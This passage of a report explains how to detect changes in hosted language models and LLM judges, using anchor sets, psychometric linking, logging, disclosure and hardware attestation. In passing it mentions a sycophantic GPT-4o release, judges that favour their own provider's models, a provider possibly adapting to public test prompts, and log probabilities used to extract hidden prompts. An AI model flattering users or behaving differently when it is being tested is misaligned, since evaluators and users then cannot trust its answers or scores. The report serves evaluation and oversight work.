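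Real scores fluctuate, which makes detection slower. If the difference alternates between 0.35 and −0.25, the average is still 0.05, but each pair of anchors multiplies the evidence by only 1.35 × 0.75 = 1.0125. The evidence then takes about 550 anchors to reach 40. A more cautious bet of 0.54 needs about 250, because it loses less when the difference is negative. Li's monitor therefore adjusts the size of its bets to the differences recorded so far.

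A separate e-process monitors the new answers for a fall in quality. A stricter judge can also set off this alarm, sometimes before the anchors have provided enough evidence that the judge changed. Li therefore uses a guard window. If the quality alarm goes off at answer 900 and the window is 300 answers, the team waits until answer 1,200 before attributing the fall to the chatbot. If the anchor alarm has gone off by then, the team concludes that the judge changed.

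Li tested this on existing collections of chatbot answers and text summaries, simulating a change partway through each run. In the main test, the judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro and the change was a stricter grading prompt. The test used 200 anchors, one for every five new answers, and a guard window of 300 answers. The table shows the results for the chatbot answers, with 60 runs in each row.

| What had really changed | Verdict: judge | Verdict: system | No alarm |
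|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 | 58 |
| System only | 2 | 41 | 17 |
| Judge only | 57 | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 53 | 7 | 0 |

Of the 120 verdicts in the last two rows, 110 were "judge", and Li counts these as correct. But in 53 of those runs the system had also got worse, which the verdict did not show. Li counts them as correct because a changed judge cannot be trusted to show whether the system has declined, so the team has to recalibrate or replace the judge and then measure the system again. With a window of 50 answers instead of 300, correct verdicts fell to 91. For the summaries, where the new prompt lowered scores more, all 120 verdicts were correct according to the paper's results table, though the figure in its text is 240.

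Replacing the judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash made the scores slightly more lenient. The monitor detected this change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. It never attributed the change to the system being evaluated, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy because the quality alarm responds only to falling scores, and a more lenient judge raises them.

Having too few anchors can lead to a wrong diagnosis, which can be worse than a slow alarm. In another test, with 50 anchors and only one for every 20 new answers, the monitor attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. The quality alarm went off long before the anchors could show that the judge had changed.

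Li also tried a z-test on the most recent anchors, repeated after each new one at a 5% significance level, which the paper describes as standard industry practice. When nothing had changed, this test raised a false alarm in 75% of the chatbot runs and 67% of the summary runs. The 5% chances add up, as they do with hourly checks of an endpoint, and even 27 independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 75% of the time. Li's e-processes raised a false alarm in 3% of runs.

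### What the anchors have to be like

Li's guarantee against false alarms applies to the anchors themselves. Using them to decide what happened to other scores requires further assumptions.

The human scores must remain a valid standard. If people's expectations of a good answer change, a judge that follows the new standard will agree less with the old human scores. Li suggests having people rescore the anchors from time to time.

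The anchors must also resemble the work that the judge is grading. If few of them contain code, they may miss a change that makes the judge stricter only about code. If they are all short answers from last year and the chatbot being graded now writes long ones, they cannot show whether the judge has started to penalise length. In Zhang and Yang's tests, the anchors overstated Gemma's shift and understated the shift between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

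Finally, the anchors should not have been in the judge's training data. A model that has memorised an essay and its published score may keep giving that score while its grading of new essays changes. Or a new version may have memorised anchors that the old one had not, so its scores for them change even though it grades unfamiliar work as before. Recognition varies between versions; Zhang and Yang found that Qwen 3.6 could identify 29% of their proposals and Qwen 3.5 only 12%. In Guo's tests on papers with published decisions, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 that it reported recognising, when about 5 would have been expected. Keeping the anchors unpublished reduces this risk, but the evaluator still has to send them to the provider each time a hosted judge scores them.

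## Where does the comparison with tests and surveys hold, and where does it fail?

A judge model does the same job as a human grader, so most of the methods testers use on graders also apply to it. A model under test corresponds to the pupil. If the provider replaces that model, a different pupil is taking the same exam, so methods that adjust for changes in the exam are of little help.

| What the methods assume | Judge model | Model under test |
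|---|---|---|
| The instrument changed | Yes | Usually not: the examinee changed |
| Something stays fixed | Yes, saved texts | Yes, the questions and answer key |
| Measuring again does not affect the result | Yes, between separate calls | Yes, between separate calls |
| There are many examinees | Yes, the texts it grades | No, one endpoint is one examinee |
| The anchors stay unfamiliar | Only if they stay out of training data | Only if they stay out of training data |
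| The old and new versions are available together | Only if the provider allows it | Only if the provider allows it |
| The people who change the instrument also want comparable scores | Often not | Yes, if evaluators control the test |
| One scale fits everything measured | Doubtful | Doubtful |

### A different pupil under the same name

Suppose a benchmark's answer key and scoring code stay the same, but a hosted model's score falls from 80% in March to 74% in September, on enough questions to rule out chance. In the earlier notation, the instrument m is unchanged, so the change in score, m(x₂) − m(x₁), comes from a change in the system. Both scores may be right, but the label is wrong because it gives two different systems the same name.

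Equating would do harm here because it would hide a real difference between two model versions. An evaluator might mistake the fall for drift in the test and add 6 points to the September score. The evaluator needs to find out which version produced which score. If that is impossible, the honest course is to report a break in the series, as NAEP did when it changed its science test.

A fixed test can still treat two versions of a model differently, which is a failure of measurement invariance. In Chen and colleagues' coding task, the scoring rule stayed the same, but it penalised the June version of GPT-4 for formatting as well as for faulty programs. Evaluators who have saved both versions' answers can rescore them with a rule that ignores formatting.

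For a judge model, saved answers serve the same purpose as the old scripts that testers mix into a new marking session. They are easier to use because an evaluator can often rescore all of them instead of a sample.

### Ten answers to the same question

A tester can't ask a pupil the same question ten times and treat the answers as independent, because the pupil will remember the question and get bored. A model doesn't tire. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) calls this the "infinite stamina of LLMs". A model also has no memory of earlier calls unless the user's program or the provider's software supplies one. A tester can therefore use ten separate calls to estimate how often a model gets a particular question right.

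Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, uses this to look for changes in single questions. The method, the reliable change index, comes from clinical psychology, where it shows whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. Cacioli puts a benchmark question in the patient's place. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers from the old and new versions of a model, then

RCI = (p₂ − p₁) / S_diff, where S_diff = √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²) and SEM = SD × √(1 − r).

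SD is the standard deviation of p across all questions. The reliability r comes from splitting each question's ten answers into two groups of five and checking how well the groups agree. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable decline.

Cacioli tested two pairs of small open-weight models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered every question ten times, for a total of 80,000 answers. Accuracy rose from 44.9% for Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% for Qwen 3. S_diff was 0.055, so one more or one fewer correct answer out of ten (a shift of 0.1) gave an index of only 1.8, which was too low to count as a change. A question had to gain or lose at least two correct answers.

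By this standard, 306 questions improved, 254 declined and 1,440 did not reliably change. Overall accuracy rose only modestly because the improvements and declines mostly cancelled out. Half of the reliable changes were at least 0.90, so the model went from almost always wrong to almost always right on those questions, or the reverse. In law, declines outnumbered improvements, so a law firm that upgraded because of the higher overall score might have received less accurate answers.

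The results for the other pair, Llama 3 and 3.1, are harder to use because the paper's counts conflict. It reports 426 reliable changes among all 2,000 questions but 591 among a subset of 952.

Cacioli also checked the counts against chance by shuffling the version labels. For Qwen, the 306 improvements narrowly exceeded the chance threshold of 299, but the 254 declines did not. The check seems to test only whether improvements outnumbered declines, because giving the 560 changes random directions would produce about 280 of each and rarely more than 299. The result therefore does not show that the declines were noise.

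Using one S_diff for every question is a more serious weakness. S_diff is small because, on many questions, the models were always right or always wrong, and such questions show no noise. Suppose both versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. Two sets of ten answers would then differ by 0.2 or more about half the time, and each such difference would count as a reliable change. This matters little for shifts as large as most of Qwen's, but it could produce many false alarms with a subtle update. Calculating the noise separately for each question would be safer.

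With a hosted model, the ten answers should also come from different days. Ten calls within an hour measure how much the answers vary within that hour, and a server fault during that time could be mistaken for a new version of the model.

Another advantage of models as examinees is that they can take every question. Few people can, so human tests are usually linked through a limited set of shared questions. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) instead links sets of questions through models that have answered all of them, using between 3,467 and 4,680 models for each benchmark.

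A single open-weight model can also help evaluators who test hosted models. If they run it on their own machine with the same software, its ability stays fixed. If its benchmark score then changes by more than noise, something in the test has changed, such as the scoring code or a hosted judge. NAEP could not make this check because it had no 17-year-old whose ability stayed at the 1984 level. The check detects only changes that affect this model's score.

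### Judges as graders

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) applies the testers' model of grader severity directly to LLM evaluation, with the tested model as the examinee, the prompt as the question and the judge model as the grader. It adds terms for biases that researchers have found in judge models, such as favouring longer answers or models from the judge's own provider.

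They applied this to MT-Bench, a benchmark that compares chatbots' answers to conversational prompts. An answer's chance of beating an equally good one rose from 50% to about 54% if it was one standard deviation longer, and to about 60% if it came from the judge's own provider. Correcting for the biases reversed the order of about 10% of model pairs.

The figure for favouritism is weakly supported. Katoch and colleagues give no confidence interval for it, and they report that their correction raised provider-affiliated models the most, although removing a judge's favouritism should lower the models it favours. The confidence interval for the length effect excludes zero. So the study is better evidence that the testers' model can be fitted to judges than that each correction is right.

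Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, treat the graded texts as the examinees. They gave seven judge models a prompt in its original form and in versions with typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. Their statistical model assigns each text one true quality, but lets each version of the prompt differ in how sharply it separates texts by quality and in its thresholds between scores. This distinguishes differences between prompts from differences between texts. The researchers consider a thoroughly reworded prompt to be a new instrument that needs its own checks.

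The same approach could compare a judge's March and September versions by substituting them for the prompts. It would assume that both versions respond to the same underlying quality. Zhang and Yang's experiments give a reason to check this assumption, since some updates changed which research proposals ranked highest.

An overlap period is also much easier to run with AI judges than with households. The Bureau of Labor Statistics needed a separate sample of households, and that sample turned out to be unusual. An evaluator can give the same texts to both versions of a judge in an afternoon, so differences between samples cannot affect the comparison.

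The difficulty is that the old version may be gone before anyone starts the comparison. This matters less for a judge than for a model under test. If the evaluator has saved last year's texts and their scores, rescoring them with the new judge still shows how the scale moved. The evaluator only loses the ability to score new texts with the old judge. Saved answers from a model under test can also be rescored, but nobody can ask a retired model new questions, so a benchmark written in October cannot include a model that its provider withdrew in September.

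### One endpoint is one examinee

Invariance tests and item response models are used to infer the properties of questions from differences between many examinees. A single model's 30% success rate on a question indicates how hard the question is for that model, but not whether the question separates strong models from weak ones. Federiakin notes that psychometric modelling is generally infeasible when the sample is one model. A judge model avoids the problem because it can grade hundreds of texts.

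Researchers who study models as examinees therefore use data from other models. Federiakin used a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, taking 3,792 models from its first version and 1,543 from its second. Even these were too few to analyse every question separately, so he worked with each model's average score on each benchmark.

Thousands of models may also provide less information than thousands of pupils. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that many of the roughly 4,500 models on the leaderboard are based on very few pretrained ones, as if a survey had interviewed many members of the same few families. NAEP can define its population as American pupils of a certain age and draw a sample, but Sühr and colleagues see no agreed definition of the population of language models. Researchers also disagree on whether a model is one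 individual or a population, since a change of prompt can make it answer like a different person.

Borrowed data may also fail to cover the model of interest. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) calibrates its anchor questions on a panel of reference models, and warns that these questions may give poor estimates of ability for a model outside the panel's range. In the extreme case, a model gets every anchor right. Under the usual formula, the higher the model's assumed ability, the more probable those answers are, so they set no upper limit on its estimated ability. Leading hosted models are especially likely to have this problem if the panel consists of weaker open-weight models.

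### Linking one benchmark to the next

Hugging Face replaced the six benchmarks on its leaderboard with six harder ones, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Federiakin proposes linking the scores by using tasks that appear in both versions as anchors.

He has not done this, and it may be hard. He names BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, as the source of shared tasks, but BIG-Bench is not among the six benchmarks he lists for the first version. Open-weight models evaluated on both sets of tests might provide a better link.

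His own results also suggest caution about putting both versions on one scale. A single general ability accounted for much of the variation between AI models, but a statistical model with only that ability fitted the first leaderboard poorly. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit that should be below 0.08, was 0.304. For the second leaderboard it was 0.134 with raw scores and 0.092 with scores corrected for guessing. The fit became acceptable only after he allowed extra correlations between particular benchmarks.

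In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) ran a linking experiment using a method called fixed-parameter calibration. They first estimate the difficulty and sharpness of the questions in one dataset from the answers of many reference models. They then choose a varied set of these questions as anchors and fix their values permanently. When a new dataset arrives, they estimate its questions' values on the existing scale and choose anchors from it too. A new model answers only the anchors, and the method uses those answers to predict its score on all the questions.

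They tested it on 395 models and six datasets from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and on 428 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were wrong by 2 to 3 percentage points on average. On the leaderboard, the correlation between the predicted and true rankings was 0.94, compared with 0.91 from averaging scores on 100 random questions without an item response model. The difference was larger with 25 questions, where the method reached 0.88 and simple averaging reached 0.82.

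This method is useful for saving money on a growing benchmark, but it is not yet a test of drift. Habba and colleagues simulated the passage of time by adding existing datasets one by one, while the models and questions stayed the same. The method's average error is about as large as the 2.8-point gain between Cacioli's two Qwen models, so it could easily miss an update of that size. It also needed about 100 reference models to work reliably on the leaderboard, and gave unstable results with 25.

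Some researchers already use linked scales to follow hosted models over several years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines benchmarks into one scale, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places other models relative to them. The index uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings and hosting companies, so a model's place on the scale may not reflect any single configuration that a customer can call. Once a provider retires one of the two anchor models, researchers can no longer test that model on new benchmarks, although its old scores still help to define the scale.

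*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which calculates a price index for AI services from the scores of 782 models, uses a benchmark as its reference point instead. It fixes the values for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and links newer benchmarks to a core group of anchor benchmarks. It also tests whether the link drifts over time, because drift would change the index.

### Leaked anchors and interested parties

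A model does not retain a question between calls, but the next version may have been trained on it. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, call this data contamination and warn that it can make a model reproduce memorised patterns instead of showing its ability. Exam boards also worry about leaks, but a leaked exam paper usually reaches only some of the candidates, whereas if a question gets into a model's training data, every copy of that model has been trained on it.

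Linking can spread the error to other scores. Suppose a new version would get 60% of 100 anchor questions right, but has memorised the answers to 20 of them. It now scores

0.20 × 100% + 0.80 × 60% = 68%.

A method that assumes the anchors are as hard as before will count the extra 8 points as ability and predict too high a score on unseen questions. Searching for outlying anchors will help if only a few have leaked, but not if the whole set was public.

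The provider of a hosted judge changes it for its own purposes, as Google changed the search engine behind Flu Trends, but the provider may also gain from the scores the judge gives. Good benchmark scores help sell a model, and a company may supply both the judge and one of the models being graded. Outsiders therefore have a reason to check the judge themselves, even without evidence that a provider has changed one to favour its own products.

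### Do language models have traits to measure?

Item response theory explains test answers by a hidden trait, such as reading ability. Sühr and colleagues object to using human tests to infer such traits in language models. They compare it to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero would not mean it was dead.

An average score on a personality test can be misleading. These tests often include statements worded in opposite directions and reverse the scores for one kind. A model that answers "4 out of 5" to everything gets 4 for half the statements and 2 for the rest, which averages to an unremarkable 3. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which three language models took a standard personality questionnaire. The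 models tended to agree with opposite statements, and their answers did not group into the five traits the questionnaire finds in people.

Federiakin agrees that language models lack traits in the human sense, but he thinks the methods can still be useful. In his view, they mostly summarise differences in performance and reveal little about the thinking that produced them. The same argument can support equating. If models that score 60 on an old test reliably score 45 on a new one, an evaluator can convert scores between the two without knowing what either test measures.

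There is some evidence of such stable relations. Sühr and colleagues cite studies in which researchers rebuilt well-known image recognition tests from scratch and found that the models stayed in much the same order, although their accuracy changed considerably. But Sühr and colleagues add that the order is stable only among models trained on the same data, and the leading hosted models do not all share the same training data.

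Fine-tuning can also change what a total score means. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, out of about 14,000. An update that improves a model's law answers by 10 percentage points raises its total by about 1.3 points, while the same improvement in chemistry adds only 0.2. This difference comes from the number of questions in each subject, not from law being a better sign of general intelligence. For this reason, Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume measurement invariance even between language models.

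Common item response models assume that an AI model with higher ability has a better chance of answering each question correctly. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,348 AI models' answers to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. But they found pairs of AI models with nearly equal total scores that succeeded on different questions.

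One pair were variants of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and their totals differed by only 17 correct answers. But on questions about humorous misspellings of names, one scored about 30 percentage points higher than the other when the right answer was A and about 35 points lower when it was C. An anchor set with more As than Cs among its right answers would have ranked them differently from one with more Cs. Successive versions of a hosted model could differ in the same way, since they may share their early training and differ only in later training.

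Part of this pattern comes from how evaluators score multiple-choice tests. Luo and colleagues found it stronger when the scoring compared the probabilities of the answer letters than when it compared the full text of the options. Better scoring can therefore make the relations steadier, but it does not remove every difference. The two large models they compared also swapped ranks between a task on adjective order and one on logical deduction.

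The reply that these relations are stable therefore needs evidence for the particular tests and models, and there is often little of it. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) found only six systems with scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. It estimates that detecting a 10% departure from the expected relation between two versions of a benchmark would take about 23 to 31 systems scored on both, assuming similar noise and spread of scores. It recommends choosing the shared systems or questions in advance so that they cover the whole range of scores and several families of models.

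Comparing two judges on the same saved texts largely avoids this dispute, because the evaluator can subtract one set of scores from the other without a theory of what the scores measure. The dispute matters again when the evaluator uses the difference to correct the scores of other texts.

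## What should be recorded, disclosed and kept available?

Evaluators can rescore old answers only if somebody kept them. They can save a model's answers, the prompts and the exact settings themselves, but only the provider can supply the old model and a reliable account of what changed around it.

### What an evaluator can record

The record below is for an invented test in which a hosted model answers 400 questions about tax forms and a hosted judge model marks each answer right or wrong. The entry for the open-weight model uses a real name and checksum from an example in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025). A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, which lets other people check they have the same file.

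| Entry | Filled in |
|---|---|
| Tested model | Requested `example-large-2026-08-12`; same name returned in all 2,000 responses |
| Judge model | Requested the alias `example-judge-latest`; `example-judge-2026-09-30` returned every time |
| Access | Provider's own API, version 2026-09-01; EU region; ordinary paid account; no reseller |
| Time | November 9, 2026, 08:10 UTC to November 13, 17:45 UTC, with the time of every call |
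| Settings | High reasoning effort; limit of 4,000 tokens; no temperature setting available; copy of the documented defaults |
| Extras | Memory, web search, tools and fallback to other models switched off |
| Prompts | Full text of both prompts, with checksums |
| Runs | Five per question, one on each day |
| Refusals and errors | 14 refusals, counted as wrong; 6 timeouts, each repeated once |
| Result | 78.4% correct; daily results 77.0%, 78.25%, 78.5%, 78.75% and 79.5% |
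| Human check | A person marked 100 randomly chosen answers and agreed with the judge on 93 |
| Anchor set | 60 old answers with human marks; judge passed 43 at the start and 42 at the end |
| Reference model | `llama3.3:70b-instruct-q8_0`, checksum d5b5e1b84868, run locally; 246 of 400 correct at the start, 244 at the end |
| Provider's notices | Checked at the start and end; no change announced for either name |
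| Raw data | Every request and response, unedited, in a public archive |

Suppose a colleague repeats the test in May 2027 under the same names and gets 73.0%. The daily results in November had a standard deviation of only 0.9 points, so chance is a poor explanation for a fall of 5.4. The judge's alias now leads to a newer version. The colleague downloads the 2,000 saved answers and has the new judge mark them, and it passes 74.0%. So

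change in the judge = 74.0 − 78.4 = −4.4 points
change in the tested system = 73.0 − 74.0 = −1.0 point.

Without the saved answers, the colleague might have blamed the whole fall on the tested model.

The other entries help prevent specific errors. The returned model name can show that a request was redirected or fell back to another model. Counting refusals separately keeps the effect of a stricter safety filter from being mistaken for a loss of knowledge. Region and account type matter because, as Ristea and Mavroudis point out, a provider may release a change in stages, test it on part of the traffic, or apply different rules to different countries and accounts.

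Baltes and colleagues recommend reporting every setting, even those left at their defaults, because the defaults may change, as they did when Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort in Claude Code. Full prompts should also be reported, as Baltes and colleagues cite research in which formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

The essay-grading study *LLM Judges as Raters* shows why it is useful to record the time of every call. One answer from Claude Sonnet 4 arrived 95 seconds after the provider began refusing requests for that model. The log made it possible to find and exclude this answer. A single answer would hardly have affected the results, but such a log would also help to locate a version change in the middle of a run.

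Unedited answers let other people revisit a researcher's choices. Some judges in that study gave marks that the exam does not allow, such as 100 on a scale with steps of 40, which Sunkavalli's rule changed to 80. Because the study kept the original marks, anyone can apply a different rule.

Its anchor set also required few calls. Twelve judges each scored 12 fixed essays at the start, at the change of day and at the end, for a total of 432 gradings, equal to about 0.4% of the study's 110,571 calls. A set of 12 essays can reveal a withdrawn model or a large shift, but not a subtle one.

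A broken prompt template would affect the local reference model's score, because that model has to answer the questions again. Rescoring old answers cannot reveal the fault, because it doesn't use the template.

Local models also tend to give steadier results. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) describes an experiment in which Barrie, Palmer and Spirling had language models and crowd workers repeat the same labelling tasks over several months. The models' labels varied more from run to run than the workers' did, except those from a Llama model on the researchers' own machine, which varied less. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the experiment compared several models with a single pool of workers, which may have understated how much people's labels vary.

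Because a model's output varies, they suggest judging a replication by whether it recovers the same distribution of results rather than the same single figure, which is why all five daily scores should be reported. But five runs in one week don't indicate how much the service will change by May.

The record includes a human check because consistent results can still be wrong. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera used ten configurations of generative models, some hosted and some open-weight, to label tweets by members of Congress as civil or uncivil, then estimated the difference in incivility between the parties. With labels by human coders, the coefficient for Republicans was negative, meaning less incivility. With the models' labels, it was positive in all ten configurations and statistically significant in eight.

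Hand-labelling a random 10% of the tweets was enough to correct the sign, but the corrected estimates were imprecise. Their 95% confidence intervals were 0.30 wide with the best model and 0.46 with the worst. The hand-labelled tweets alone gave a narrower interval of 0.25. A weighted combination of three open-weight models did about as well as the hand labels alone. The correction also requires a random sample, so it fails if researchers label whichever texts are easiest or most recent.

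### Existing reporting rules

Several fields have written rules that cover part of such a record. In medicine, *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) sets out 19 main items. Researchers have to give the model's name, version and last date of training, the relevant settings, and, if the model is closed, the date they ran it. If they update the model, they should report how the updated version performed.

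The software engineering guidelines require researchers to report the version, the date, the settings they chose and all their prompts. They recommend also reporting default settings and any checksums or fingerprints, and including an open model for comparison. Baltes and colleagues warn that a fingerprint can only help detect a change; it does not let anyone call the old configuration again.

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues) contains 14 items that each won more than two-thirds of an expert panel's votes. They include the exact model version, the date of access and whether the model retained information from earlier conversations. The template, *GUIDE-LLM* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026), also has space for the number of runs and the exact name and version of the API. Conversation transcripts and comparisons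 with other models are optional because they fell short of the two-thirds threshold.

Neither TRIPOD-LLM nor this checklist includes recording the region or rescoring an anchor set. A study could follow either one completely and still miss a model change that happened halfway through. The rules mostly help readers understand what the researchers did, but they don't show whether the model stayed the same during the study.

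Researchers often leave out basic details. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined 74 reports of medical trials and found that only 17 fully met the item on the model version in CONSORT-AI, the existing reporting standard. To do so, a report also had to state, for example, whether the version changed during the trial, so some of the other 57 probably did name a version. CONSORT-AI dates from 2020 and does not cover system prompts, inference settings or the means of access. A smaller review, *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, found that none of its eight studies had published its prompts in full and only two had reported model parameters.

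Journals could probably achieve more by requiring the log file than by adding items to a checklist. The evaluator's program can write most of the log automatically, and a reviewer can see at once whether it is there.

### What testers expect when a test changes

Three US professional bodies, including the American Educational Research Association (AERA), jointly produced the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The 2014 edition is free to download from AERA's page *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. *When should a test be updated or revised* (2021), a guide from the test publisher PAR, quotes the *Standards*' rule that a revision is necessary when new research, changes in the subject or new uses suggest that a test no longer fully suits its purpose. PAR also cites an International Test Commission guideline that requires publishers to justify the need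 for a revised test. Under the *Standards*, publishers should also tell users what changed and how comparable scores on the old and new versions are.

Almost no update to a hosted judge model meets these expectations, but the provider may not be to blame. It sells a general-purpose model and has not promised to run anyone's test. Benchmark maintainers are closer to a test publisher, because they choose the judge and publish the scores. On this view, they should announce a new judge, explain why they need it and publish a comparison of the old and new judges on the same saved answers.

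They can't do all of this without the provider's help. AERA's announcement of the 2014 edition, *New Edition of Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing To Be Released*, described a tension between proprietary algorithms and test users' need to evaluate complex applications, such as the automated scoring of essays. Hosted judges have made this tension worse, because the algorithm is secret and can also change while the test is in use.

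### What providers could disclose

A version string with a separate number for each layer of the configuration would be more informative than a single code for the whole, which would change too often to be much use, as OpenAI's fingerprints did. If a response comes with `weights-3/prompt-12/filter-7/software-41` and the string a week later is `weights-3/prompt-13/filter-7/software-41`, the evaluator knows that the system prompt has changed but the weights have not.

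Such a string could also expose changes the company did not intend. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of Grok with an altered system prompt. The official explanations were rogue employees in two cases and a bad update in the third. A version string would have made the change visible immediately, as long as the running system generated it. If employees had to update the string by hand, a rogue employee could leave it unchanged.

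Evaluators could use a dated change log to interpret the numbers. A useful entry would list the names of the affected models, the start and end times, the layer that changed, the share of requests affected, the regions and the expected effect. Anthropic's account of its 2025 server faults included much of this information, but it came only after the damage was done. Providers cannot log bugs they have not noticed, so evaluators would still need their anchor sets.

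Detailed logs might help attackers. If an entry showed that a filter had become more lenient on a certain kind of request, attackers would know what to try. The company could instead disclose the time of each change and the layer it affected immediately, then publish the details a few months later, when evaluators could still use them to explain odd results. It could also publish a checksum of its system prompt without revealing the text. It would have to add secret random characters to the text before computing the checksum, because otherwise an attacker could guess a short prompt and check each guess against the checksum.

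Advance notice makes sense for planned changes, such as pointing an alias at a new model, but some safety fixes cannot wait. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, and a month's notice would only have prolonged the problem. A provider can still update the version string at the same time as an urgent fix, without delaying it, and write the explanation afterwards.

For planned changes, the notice should give the new snapshot's name and the date of the switch so that evaluators can plan how to use the overlap period. The 36 days Google allowed for one of its Flash models would be short for a university team that first had to find funding.

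### Keeping retired models

Old models take up storage, and running them uses chips that could serve paying customers. Some also have known safety problems. It would be unreasonable to expect OpenAI to keep the sycophantic GPT-4o generally available for the sake of research.

However, researchers seldom need constant access to an old model. A provider could load the model for one week every six months for approved researchers, or it could accept a file of prompts and send back the answers. Restricting access would also reduce the safety risk, because an old model that grades a thousand saved essays for a research team is unlikely to harm anyone.

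Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of its retired models makes this possible in the future, but it doesn't give researchers access now. To restore the old system, the company would also have to keep the system prompts, filters and inference software, and the chips may have changed by then. Researchers could check the revived model against archived answers. If its answers to the same prompts are statistically indistinguishable from the archived ones, it is probably close enough to the original for that kind of test.

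### Log probabilities

Log probabilities would let outsiders monitor an endpoint for a few cents a year, but providers have reasons to withhold them. Chauvin and colleagues note that researchers have used log probabilities to reconstruct hidden prompts from a model's output. Others have used them to extract proprietary details, including one of the model's layers and the size of its internal representations.

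Monitoring would need only the log probabilities of the first token in reply to a few fixed prompts, far less than a full feed. A provider could release log probabilities for those prompts alone, but it could then easily give them special treatment. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest splitting the prompts that outsiders use for such checks into a public set, which anyone can use to repeat a check, and a secret set, which auditors replace from time to time. If results from the public prompts stay steady while those from the secret ones shift, the provider may have adapted to the test.

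### Proof from the hardware

Relying on a version string means trusting the provider to report it honestly. Attestation reduces the need for that trust by using a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor where even the machine's operator should not be able to alter the running program.

When the model starts up, the hardware calculates a hash of the weights, software and settings, much as Git does for a version of a program. The hardware then issues a signed report that ties this hash to a digital key, and the environment running the model signs each answer with that key. An evaluator can check the signature and compare the hash with the one from an earlier test without seeing the weights. If the hashes match, the same configuration produced both answers.

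This would solve the problem for auditors who test a model before its release. The auditor would record the preview's code, and anyone could later check whether the released model has the same one. For OpenAI's o3, the codes would have differed, so readers could have seen that the December scores did not belong to the model released in April.

A matching code does not show that the model is safe or accurate. A different code shows that something changed, but not what changed or whether it matters, since even a harmless software update would produce a new one. Attestation therefore works best with a change log. It also covers only what runs inside the sealed environment, so the code will not reflect a change to a filter that runs on another machine and blocks requests before they reach the model.

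Evaluators would have to trust both the provider and the chip's maker, whose key authenticates the report. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, the provider has to set up the environment correctly and run it honestly. After that, it cannot tamper with the signed answers without detection. But if the provider controls the whole attestation system, the proof is weak.

Ristea and Mavroudis do not estimate the cost of attestation, but they say it would require suitable hardware on a commercial scale, a lot of engineering, and a key-management system that does not yet exist for AI services. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic alternative, would let a provider prove which model it had used without revealing anything else about the model, but they are still being researched. Ristea and Mavroudis consider attestation most suitable for regulation, where companies have a reason to cooperate and a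 false claim could do the most harm.

### What regulators could require

Developers of commercial models don't have to announce most changes publicly. Feuerriegel and colleagues observe that they have no obligation to do so, but Ristea and Mavroudis report that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, SB 53, requires companies to disclose a "substantial modification". They also say the EU's AI Act requires providers to document a model's architecture, training and data governance, and requires risk assessments and continuing audits for models that pose systemic risks.

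These laws are meant to prevent harm, so a change can be far too small to fall under them but large enough to spoil a comparison. Few lawyers, for example, would call the single line that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt a substantial modification. Evaluators therefore can't treat the absence of a legal notice as evidence that a model hasn't changed.

If an auditor has approved a model and nobody can tell whether it has changed, the regulator can either order new audits on a fixed schedule or treat every answer as coming from an unapproved system. Ristea and Mavroudis consider both options burdensome. It would be less burdensome to write the version string into the audit certificate and make the certificate lapse when certain parts of the string change.

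US regulation of medical devices shows how to decide which parts. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer tells the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) which changes it expects to make to its software, how it will test them and how it will assess their effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

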